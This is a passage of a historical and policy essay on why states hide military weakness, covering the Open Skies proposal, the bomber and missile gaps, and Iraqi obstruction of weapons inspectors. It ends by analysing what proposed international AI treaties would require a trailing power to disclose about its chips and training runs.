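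Other evidence suggests that the Americans were prepared for the Soviets to accept. When the advisers met on 20 July, nobody argued against the proposal, according to a participant's account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*. They debated only whether Eisenhower should present it alone or as part of a longer statement on disarmament. Stassen then set up eight task forces to work out the details, with a draft due by November. In the National Security Council, where there was no foreign audience to impress, Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as "a propaganda stunt", and Eisenhower suggested accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that would help.

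*Open Skies*, a scholarly study of the proposal, concludes that the offer was meant to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and, if it succeeded, to lift the secrecy around Soviet military activity. The United States would have gained from either answer, since a refusal would embarrass Moscow and an acceptance would supply photographs that American intelligence badly wanted.

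### Equal terms for unequal countries

Open Skies would have given both governments the same right to photograph each other's territory from the air, but the Soviets already knew far more about the United States than the Americans knew about the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), anyone could photograph 99% of American territory with little risk by hiring a private aeroplane, and the Russians had surely done so already. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy because Soviet defences shot down reconnaissance aircraft that flew far past the border, and camera-carrying balloons drifted with the wind. The 99% figure was not measured, but the magazine advocated for American airpower and had no reason to make the offer look one-sided.

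According to American Heritage's *But On The Other Hand…*, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American strategic bombers, had already sent reconnaissance planes over Soviet territory, including the naval base at Vladivostok. Such flights could cover only parts of a country that size.

The Soviet Union would still have gained something from the plan. It faced a much stronger bomber force and had good reason to want early warning of an attack, and Soviet military newspapers had been printing articles about surprise attack for months. But the plan, as Eisenhower first presented it, covered only the territory of the two countries. Many American bombers would have flown from bases in allied states, and Soviet aircraft would have had no right to inspect them.

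### The balance of forces

Khrushchev had a weakness to hide. By commonly used estimates, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955 and the Soviet Union had about 200. The American Strategic Air Command had roughly 1,300 bombers, most of them medium-range jets that could strike the Soviet Union from overseas bases or by refuelling in the air. The Soviet air force also had many bombers, but most were copies of an American wartime model that could not fly to the United States and back, and at most a few dozen were newer long-range aircraft.

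Aerial photographs would have shown American analysts how many Soviet bombers could reach the United States and exactly where they were parked, though not how many warheads the Soviet Union had, since those could be stored indoors. Revealing the number and location of the bombers was more dangerous for the Soviet Union because it had so few. A surprise attack on a handful of known airfields might have destroyed most of its ability to strike back, and it had too few weapons to do the same to the United States.

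So Open Skies would have exposed the Soviet Union both to harder bargaining and to a more effective attack.

### "100 percent negative"

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, was chairing the session when Eisenhower spoke, and he responded politely. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he did not share Bulganin's optimism. Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was with Eisenhower during the conversation. His *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative".

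Khrushchev argued that the plan would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the "fragmentary information" they already had. He also objected that it left armaments as they were and even allowed them to grow, when the way to reduce tension was to reduce arms. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, agreed. Eisenhower remarked that Zhukov would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev answered that this was true in wartime.

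Khrushchev also called the proposal impractical and mainly propaganda, Eisenhower told the National Security Council a week later. He asked the president to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower said he would take the Soviet plan if Khrushchev took his, and Khrushchev, in Eisenhower's telling, "ran out". The next day Khrushchev complained in front of others about people who made proposals they knew would be rejected. Eisenhower looked at him and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president.

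The Soviet plan would have stationed inspectors at control posts in large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for the troop and weapons movements that, in the Soviet view, had to come before a major attack. Eisenhower thought the plan needed too many inspectors. Another defect was that bombers could strike before the armies moved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Soviet officials never made clear whether the posts would be mobile or what equipment they would have.

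Over the following months the Soviet objections changed. On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that "one can conceal anything" in them. He also complained that the plan ignored forces stationed in other states. On 19 September he wrote to Eisenhower with further questions and objections but kept the discussion open. The letter was also for the public, and Scînteia tineretului (1955), the newspaper of Romania's Communist youth organisation, announced its text on the front page on 25 September. In *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1955), who was ill, replied on 11 October that he was encouraged to see the proposal receive such full consideration.

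His encouragement was premature. The United States met one of Bulganin's complaints by offering to include both countries' overseas bases, but Moscow still did not accept. In the autumn and winter, Soviet statements began to describe the flights as a menace that would identify targets for the American air force. In November Molotov offered to consider aerial photography favourably, but only in the "final stage" of reducing armaments and banning atomic weapons. Since both governments had admitted that they could not enforce such a ban, they would probably never have reached the final stage.

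### Was Khrushchev hiding weakness?

In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Sergei Khrushchev gives the clearest statement that his father refused in order to hide Soviet weakness. He writes that Western leaders took the refusal to mean the Soviet Union must be hiding something very dangerous, when its secret was that it "had nothing to hide". By his account, his father worried that Western governments might risk a nuclear attack once they knew the true state of Soviet forces.

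Sergei Khrushchev was twenty in 1955 and close to his father, so he could well have heard this at home. But he wrote decades later, and he gives the motive in his own words and quotes no conversation. The one scene he describes in detail supports a slightly different reason. His father brought home a brochure about Open Skies that Eisenhower had given him. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, began with a whole city and ended with a man in a lounge chair reading a newspaper. Sergei writes that the pictures convinced his father that American planes must stay out of Soviet skies. A strong state with secrets might have reacted the same way. But the story casts doubt on Bulganin's speech, because Khrushchev apparently thought the cameras worked very well.

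Some support comes from Oleg Troyanovsky, an aide to Khrushchev. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled that officials several times suggested protesting about American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Khrushchev refused because Soviet forces could not yet shoot the planes down and a protest would "show our weakness". Troyanovsky also said that bluffing was part of Khrushchev's strategy. In Britain in April 1956, for example, Khrushchev falsely claimed that Soviet missiles could hit any spot in the world.

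Sergei Khrushchev also remembers his father's reluctance to protest, so two witnesses agree that Khrushchev disliked letting Americans see what he lacked. But both memories concern a humiliation that began a year after Geneva, which may have shaped how Sergei came to explain the earlier refusal. Nikita Khrushchev gave his own account of the conference in *Khrushchev Remembers*, but he dictated it after losing power, when he had little to lose by admitting he had been weak. A Soviet document from the summer of 1955 would be better evidence than either man's recollection, especially one that discussed what the photographs would show.

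The control posts that the Soviet government proposed are evidence from the time about why it refused Open Skies. They would have put foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, so the government was not refusing all inspection on principle. The posts would have revealed large troop movements, and the Soviet army was strong. They would have revealed much less about bomber bases away from the main junctions, or about how few long-range aircraft the country had. A state with a large army and a small bomber force would choose roughly this plan if it wanted to hide how few bombers it had. So would a state that expected war to begin with marching armies, and Eisenhower took the proposal as a sign that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare.

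### Spying without disarmament

Khrushchev called Open Skies espionage, and American papers show that he was largely right, so the charge can be explained without assuming that he was hiding Soviet weakness. The Intelligence Advisory Committee, which coordinated the American intelligence agencies, set up a task force on the proposal. Its papers survive in a file released as the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955). The task force classed the plan under "security", as opposed to disarmament, and described it as adding direct observation to existing methods of intelligence collection. It anticipated coverage of "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". It also proposed to consider other kinds of inspection, because the limit to photography might be "more implied than intended".

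Stassen's task forces covered steel, power, industry and budgets as well as the armed services, and their work included a list of intelligence targets for inspection. A target here meant a place to watch, and warning of an attack depends on knowing which places to watch. But the Soviet government could not have been sure that the list would never be used to plan bombing.

The objection that the plan contained no disarmament also had merit. In 1952 the Western powers had proposed limiting the American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States felt safe proposing this because it expected a refusal. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted the figures. After Geneva, the United States shelved its earlier positions on disarmament, and for a while Stassen would discuss little except aerial inspection. Britain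 and France were uneasy too, because European voters wanted fewer weapons and a plan that looked like inspection without disarmament was hard to defend.

If Moscow objected to the order of steps, it should have become more willing when the order changed. In the summer of 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that aerial inspection could be an "integral part" of disarmament and no longer had to come first. He also hinted that the flights could begin over a token part of each country. The Soviet Union had moved a little too. In March 1956 it had proposed that states consider aerial photography at some unspecified stage of disarmament, "when confidence among states has been strengthened". Yet Gromyko called the flights "notorious" that summer and did not respond directly to Lodge.

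That silence counts against the idea that the order of steps alone explains the refusal, but the test is flawed. By then the United States had also withdrawn its support for the limit of 1.5 million men and offered to cut its own forces only to 2.5 million. Washington was therefore offering Moscow a better order of steps but less disarmament.

The labour camps may have been another political reason for the refusal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the risk that the United States could publish photographs of them to great effect must have weighed heavily in 1955. This is a reasonable guess, but the same reason would apply to a stronger Soviet Union, which would also have had camps to hide.

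Soviet objections to spying and to inspection without disarmament are well documented, but the evidence that Khrushchev feared exposing Soviet weakness comes mainly from his son's later account. These motives could also have reinforced each other, since a weak state has more to lose when a rival's intelligence service confirms what it suspects, and more to gain from insisting that the rival disarm first. Fear of exposing weakness is a more plausible motive here than in 1946, because American bombers could have exploited what the cameras recorded and someone close to the decision described the fear. Still, we cannot distinguish that fear from an ordinary dislike of spies using only what Soviet officials said at the time.

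### How Washington read the refusal

The National Security Council's discussion of 28 July does not support Sergei Khrushchev's other claim, that the refusal made Western leaders suspect a hidden danger. Nobody is recorded as suggesting that the Soviet Union had refused because it was stronger or weaker than it looked. Eisenhower thought that Nikita Khrushchev's two outbursts revealed a disagreement among the Soviet delegates, some of whom took the offer seriously. Dulles was pleased that the conference had put the Soviet Union on the defensive.

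American officials sometimes looked for signs of strength in what Moscow disclosed. At the same meeting, Dulles mentioned that the Soviet Union had promised 50 kilograms of fissionable material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon, to a new international atomic energy agency. The United States had first offered 200 kilograms and then doubled the amount. Dulles wondered whether the Soviet figure meant anything. He drew no conclusion in the published minutes, but he was trying to learn about the Soviet stockpile from the amount promised.

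Eisenhower could learn less from the refusal of Open Skies. By the unravelling argument, officials should have treated it as an admission of weakness, but only if they expected strong states to accept inspection. The Soviet Union had resisted inspection since 1946, when it had no atomic bomb, and in October 1956 Eisenhower told Bulganin that the Soviet government had "steadfastly refused" inspection and control. Americans who expected Moscow to refuse however many bombers it had could not infer the number from another refusal. In 1956, fear spread in Washington that the Soviet Union was building more long-range bombers than the United States, and early U-2 photographs soon showed far fewer than analysts had expected.

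## Did hiding weakness serve the states that tried it?

The first American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, less than a year after Nikita Khrushchev refused Open Skies, but the true size of the Soviet long-range force stayed in doubt until 1961. Iraq also left its rivals uncertain about its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. It destroyed the banned ones but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this, and it lost the war that followed in 2003. In both cases the facts eventually became known, so we can compare the benefits of secrecy with the harm it did.

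### Two gaps that never existed

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Soviet pilots flew past in new long-range jet bombers and then, by the usual account, circled out of sight and flew past again. American analysts, who had few other facts, estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build, assumed that Moscow would build them, and predicted a fleet larger than the American one. Politicians called the difference the bomber gap, and in 1956 Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested.

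The missile gap came next. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and Khrushchev later boasted of making missiles "like sausages". In the interview published by the National Security Archive, his aide Troyanovsky laughed when asked whether this was true and said it was not.

The American forecasts in the table come from declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which the intelligence agencies wrote jointly. The figures are rounded.

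| Date of forecast | What analysts expected | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 700 to 800 heavy bombers by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| 1958 | About 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962 | A few dozen |
| Early 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | Four launchers, plus test pads |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place | Four launchers, plus test pads |
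| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place | Four launchers, plus test pads |

The agencies disagreed, and the air force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, usually gave the highest figures. A declassified history released by the Department of Defense describes air force intelligence insisting that the Soviets had a very large number of missile sites in use or under construction, while Khrushchev's public statements served to "fan the flames". So his boasts helped the Americans arguing for a bigger arsenal.

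### How the cameras ended the secret

Work on the U-2 began in 1954. In *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (1960), Dulles, then director of the CIA, explained that the agency hurried the plane into service because Moscow had rejected Open Skies. By refusing, the Soviet Union therefore lost the right Eisenhower had offered it to photograph the United States in return.

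The photographs confirmed where the Soviet long-range bombers were based and that their production had fallen sharply. They also gave Washington its first firm information on the size and location of Soviet uranium mining, which Baruch's surveyors would have reported a decade earlier. Dulles told the senators that American commanders could now make a "more efficient and confident allocation of aircraft, crews and weapons", and that bomber crews could find their targets more easily. Khrushchev was right that aerial photographs would help the Americans plan an attack.

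By Sergei Khrushchev's count, the U-2 that Soviet missiles shot down on 1 May 1960 was flying only the twenty-fourth mission over the country. Photographs from these flights could show a missile site but could not prove that there were none in the areas the planes had missed.

Both governments also kept the flights quiet. Nikita Khrushchev did not want his people to know that foreign planes crossed their country unpunished, and Eisenhower would not reassure the public by citing secret photographs. Belief in a missile gap therefore persisted after the flights had uncovered much of what the Soviets were hiding, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

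Satellites settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 an American satellite returned a capsule of film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and further missions in 1961 let analysts check the areas where missiles were most likely to be. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was "in our favor". The written estimates did not reflect this until September, so he may have remembered the discovery as quicker than it was. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, embarrassed the White House when he told reporters of the finding early that year. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, a Republican newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

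On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, what the government now believed, without giving Soviet numbers. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 American heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could launch by attacking first. According to Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, he added that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, later wrote that officials also briefed allied governments they knew Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same message in private.

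### Did exposure bring an attack?

The United States did not attack, although its officials had studied a strike. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, a White House aide named Carl Kaysen wrote a plan for a small surprise strike on Soviet bombers and missiles. The existing war plan would have sent nearly every American weapon against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Kaysen's plan needed only a few dozen bombers, flying low to avoid radar, and he thought it might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. He could consider it because the Soviet force was so small. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who described the plan in *The Atlantic* in 2001, reports that it outraged Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel.

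Kennedy took the possibility seriously enough to question his generals about it that month. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, told him that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. The plan's weakness was that if the strike missed even a few Soviet weapons, they could kill millions of Americans. Kaysen was also planning for a war that might grow out of a fight over Berlin, not for an attack on a rival because it was weak.

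These papers give some support to Khrushchev's fear, since American planners considered a first strike more seriously as they learned how little the Soviet Union had. They do not show that revealing Soviet weakness in 1955 would have led to one. Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war by early that year, though it did so in a secret policy document that Khrushchev could not rely on.

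Exposure may also have harmed the Soviet Union less directly. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. They would have at least doubled the number of land-based Soviet missiles able to do so. Hilsman thought Khrushchev was trying to correct the imbalance that Gilpatric had made public. Other historians, including Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, put more weight on his wish to protect Cuba after the American-backed invasion of April 1961. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave both reasons. Even if Hilsman was right, Khrushchev was responding to the imbalance itself, which Gilpatric's speech had only stopped him from disguising.

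He again relied on secrecy, and a U-2 again defeated him, photographing the sites in October 1962 before all the missiles were ready.

### What the Soviet Union bought and paid for

Secrecy gave Khrushchev some bargaining power. From 1958 he issued ultimatums demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin, and Troyanovsky thought there was "some bluffing" in them. Khrushchev won meetings with American presidents and a tour of the United States, but the troops stayed. He dropped his latest deadline a few days before Gilpatric spoke.

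He also gained time. By common estimates the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1962, over fifteen times as many as in 1955. By the time the Americans knew how few missiles it had, attacking it had become much more dangerous. But secrecy was responsible for that gain only if Washington would have attacked a country it knew to be weak, and the evidence suggests it would not have.

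Soviet concealment explains only part of the American build-up. The American stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1955 and 1962, to about 25,000 warheads, and the two imaginary gaps helped supporters of more spending win their case. But the build-up continued after the gaps disappeared. In the speech announcing American superiority, Gilpatric said that the government had sped up deliveries of missile submarines and enlarged its capacity to build Minuteman missiles. Edward Murrow (1961), who ran the US Information Agency, told his staff that one reason for strengthening American forces was to make the margin of superiority "even wider and more secure".

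The United States built more weapons when it feared it was behind and kept building them after it knew it was ahead. Opening Soviet airfields in 1955 might have removed one argument for American spending, but the Soviet government could not have counted on the United States to stop. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength probably did the most harm between 1957 and 1960, when Eisenhower was trying to hold spending down and his critics could cite Khrushchev's boasts.

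### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

Khrushchev claimed weapons he did not have. Iraq's government denied having weapons that it really had destroyed, and few people in Washington believed it.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that Iraq bore the burden of proof and had to declare everything, and that the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. UNSCOM, a UN body, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear one.

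*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraqi decisions based partly on Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings, explains how Iraq ruined its chance of proving that it had destroyed its weapons. In 1991 Saddam ordered his officials to destroy them in secret, along with many of the records that could have proved it. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about what foreigners already knew. At one laboratory, engineers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and put up a replica without traces of enriched uranium.

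In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it had hidden on Kamil's chicken farm. Inspectors learned that Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which they had not suspected. The CIA decided years later that the large-scale concealment had ended at this point, but at the time Western officials concluded that a government able to hide such weapons could be hiding more. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how admitting more made the end of sanctions less likely, while denying everything kept them in place.

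### Bodyguards, Iran or a lost cause?

After 1995 Iraq had little left to hide except the arrangements that kept Saddam alive. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it kept obstructing inspections to protect those arrangements. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. Inspectors also wanted access to the office that had both hidden the weapons programmes and guarded him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime.

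The fear had a basis. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, which Keiger (2006) considers a crucial weakness, so it depended on governments that did. The CIA placed its people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to communicate with coup plotters. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used an inspection team to plant listening devices in Iraq. A few weeks earlier, American and British forces had bombed the country for four days, and many of their targets belonged to the organisations that guarded Saddam. Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this danger.

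The better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. He said as much after his capture, telling the FBI agent George Piro in June 2004 that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*. He also said that the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage, a concern that would make sense even if he had not been bluffing.

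There are reasons to doubt that Saddam was bluffing to frighten Iran. He gave that explanation as a prisoner, after his defeat, and emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) argues that his questioners wanted particular admissions about his plans. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the Iranian motive in the Iraqi records. Iraq also told the United Nations repeatedly that it had no banned weapons, which would have weakened the bluff, although Saddam may have expected Tehran not to believe it.

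Iraq's leaders had also stopped expecting anything in return for openness. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said in March 1997 that she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq complied on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam's government. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He ended cooperation in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, shortly before the bombing.

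These explanations fit different years. Fear of punishment for past programmes best explains the concealment before 1995. Fear for Saddam's safety and lost hope of sanctions relief best explain the quarrels over palaces between 1996 and 1998. The evidence that Saddam was bluffing Iran is the weakest of the three, but such a bluff could have made him less troubled by the suspicion he aroused. Only this last motive involves hiding military weakness, as Khrushchev did.

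### How Washington filled in the blanks

In a 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". Coe and Vaynman note that the agencies' conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so analysts did not expect direct evidence or worry about its absence. When Washington was considering whether to overthrow Saddam, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* described more than seven years of Iraqi tricks as "all aimed at protecting the country's programs". An opinion piece, The National Interest's *Saddam, Nikita and Virtual Weapons of Mass Destruction*, called it "laughable" that such a regime would destroy its weapons without keeping the paperwork, which is roughly what Iraq had done.

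Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which doubt about its weapons can protect an unarmed state, does not fit how American officials reasoned about Iraq in 2002. Such doubt gives a state little protection from a government that fears what that state may become. The officials treated Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was armed or soon would be, and they wanted to attack before it grew stronger.

Saddam's gains are harder to identify. He stayed in power for twelve years after the Gulf War, and his security services broke up a 1996 coup plot involving the CIA, but nobody can measure how much blocking inspections helped. After 1998 he also had four years with no inspectors in the country. But his obstruction accounted for part of the long sanctions, left suspicions unchecked during those four years and, on Coe and Vaynman's account, led to the invasion that ended his rule.

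### Would openness have prevented the war?

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam, he would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, the United States would have been satisfied that he had disarmed, and the war would not have happened. This follows from their model, which assumes that the state demanding inspections prefers a reliable deal to conflict.

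The history of 2002 and 2003 makes that assumption doubtful. Under threat of war, Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. They made hundreds of visits, including to palaces, and found no stocks of weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Butt (2019) argues in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* that Washington fought to demonstrate its power and was not mainly concerned with weapons. If he is right, better inspections would have removed a justification for the war but not the reason for it.

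This late opening is a weak test of what early openness could have done. By 2002 American officials remembered years of Iraqi lies. Iraqi officials also feared that admitting past deceptions would strengthen the case for war, and the government struggled to make its subordinates cooperate with the inspectors, as Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraqi records. Saddam also seems to have thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If so, he could have taken the demand for proof as a pretext.

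Saddam himself admitted to the FBI that he should have let the United Nations watch the destruction of his weapons after the Gulf War, according to The Spokesman-Review. Inspectors at a weapons dump in 1991 would have learned little about his bodyguards, and they would have had the proof of destruction that Iraq lacked in 2003. Much of the damage therefore came from destroying weapons and records in secret in 1991, which was not necessary to protect Saddam. Given American politics, witnessed destruction might not have ended the sanctions, but it would have left much less reason to presume that Iraq still had weapons.

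Neither case can show how often concealment works. Historians write about the Soviet and Iraqi secrets because they came out, and a state that hid its weakness until it was no longer weak might never appear in the record. We also can't know what would have happened if the Soviets had opened their airfields in 1955. The American documents show what officials planned in 1961, when they knew Soviet forces were small. By then a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed American cities, whereas fewer could have reached them in 1955.

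## What would AI agreements ask a trailing power to disclose, and in what order?

In 1955 the Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach the United States, and aerial photographs would have shown this. In AI, China trails the United States by different amounts in compute, models and chipmaking, so what a disclosure would reveal depends on which of these it covers.

### Three gaps of different sizes

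China is furthest behind in compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 5.5%. The true share could be higher, because hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner and smugglers may have taken some of them to China. A count by owner also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

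The gap in models looks much smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They relied on data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models on standard tests. Scores from 2025 may be out of date, and they leave out unreleased models.

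Chipmaking is harder to measure with a single number. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory the chips need. So the American advantage depends partly on other countries' factories and on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Scher and colleagues say China has an emerging supply chain of its own that makes some notable AI chips.

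China would look nearly level with the leading power if judged by its models, but further behind if judged by its chip count. A government in that position might readily let foreigners test its models but resist letting them count its chips. Outsiders already have a rough count, though, so how much China lost by declaring its chips would depend on how much the declaration added to what they know.

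### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would halt its development, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would have the same duties:

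- They would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many.
- Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, they would show all the training code and data to a central technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Within 120 days, they would submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and they would update it every 90 days.
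- They would accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites, and admit inspectors to a suspected undeclared site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

As few as three ordinary AI servers in one building would require registration. The technical body would also have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received, so any filtering would have to happen before the information reached it.

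China would have one protection that Baruch's plan denied the Soviet Union, a veto over searches of suspected sites. It would sit with the United States on a council that decides by consensus, so either country could block a search. China could stop a visit it thought was a pretext for spying, but it could also stop one that would catch it cheating, and the United States could do the same.

### Limits first or disclosure first?

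The finished treaty would not let the leader keep building while inspectors worked, so it is not inspection-first. The article on training allows no grace period, while the chip register is due 120 days after the treaty takes effect. American developers would therefore have to stop their largest training runs before China had to list its chips. The United States would still keep what it had already made, because both countries could go on running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

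The route to the treaty has a different order. Scher and colleagues sketch it in an appendix and call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, begin tracking chips and research, and make limited declarations of what they find.
2. They exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover the purpose of each system, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not algorithms or model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Each side also gives notice of major training runs.
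3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The limits take effect.

Every disclosure on this list is mutual, but the first two steps come before any limit on what the leader may build. If the talks collapsed at the third step, the United States would still have its chips and models, and it would know where China's data centres were and how much they could do. China would have learned the same about American data centres, but less of that would be new. Epoch AI has already used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's frontier chips, and permits and company documents are easier to get in an open country.

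The concession most useful to China would also come late. AI chip sales within the coalition would be presumed approved, which would largely end American controls on chip exports to China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so the United States could still block them. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. China might therefore close some of the gap in compute while the treaty kept Chinese chipmaking roughly where it was.

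Scher and colleagues discuss unequal costs, but mainly the leader's. Among the plan's drawbacks, they list the loss of the American technological lead and leaks of sensitive information, but no cost particular to the trailing country. They also worry that some parties might see gentler inspection of sensitive sites as unfair. The draft allows inspection to differ between sites, so in principle a weaker state could use the same clause to ask for lighter monitoring of the places it most needed to protect.

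### Other proposals

The other main proposals focus more on how to check an agreement than on how to reach one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a "Prover", which must show that it has kept the rules, and a "Verifier", which checks. The Prover would declare which large clusters it owned and how it used them. Its declarations of use would include model weights, training code and data, submitted through technology designed to let the Verifier test them without taking a copy. Either country could play either role, and neither has to go first.

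Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with the location of data centres that house AI chips and the number of chips in each. States would report both, and inspectors would check a random sample. Data-centre operators would also keep a registry of the work their chips did. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an agreement, at least for a time, if export controls and strong protection of model weights preserved its lead. They also favour using export controls to concentrate chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part. Export controls would then both hold back the trailing power and make monitoring easier for the leader.

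Koopmanschap and Barten compare the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the three above. Seven have a registry of chip locations and seven have on-site inspectors. Five require reports on how owners use their compute, and three would have a monitor re-run declared work to check the result. None of the categories they compare distinguishes a leading state from a trailing one. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and objections based on sovereignty, where a weaker state's complaints would mostly fall.

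The heaviest disclosure would come at the beginning. States would declare most of their existing chips when they joined an agreement, and monitors would then look for any they had hidden. If the agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, later searches would matter less. A trailing power therefore could not spread its largest disclosure over many years unless the negotiators deliberately allowed it.

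### How much would monitors need to know?

A list of chips would not prove that a country had kept to a training limit, because the same chips can run existing models or train forbidden ones. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows how its chips were used for enough of the time that too little is left to break the limit.

The stricter the limit, the more the operator has to explain. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips working at half their peak speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year. To rule out one forbidden run there, monitors would have to account for almost every hour of the chips' work.

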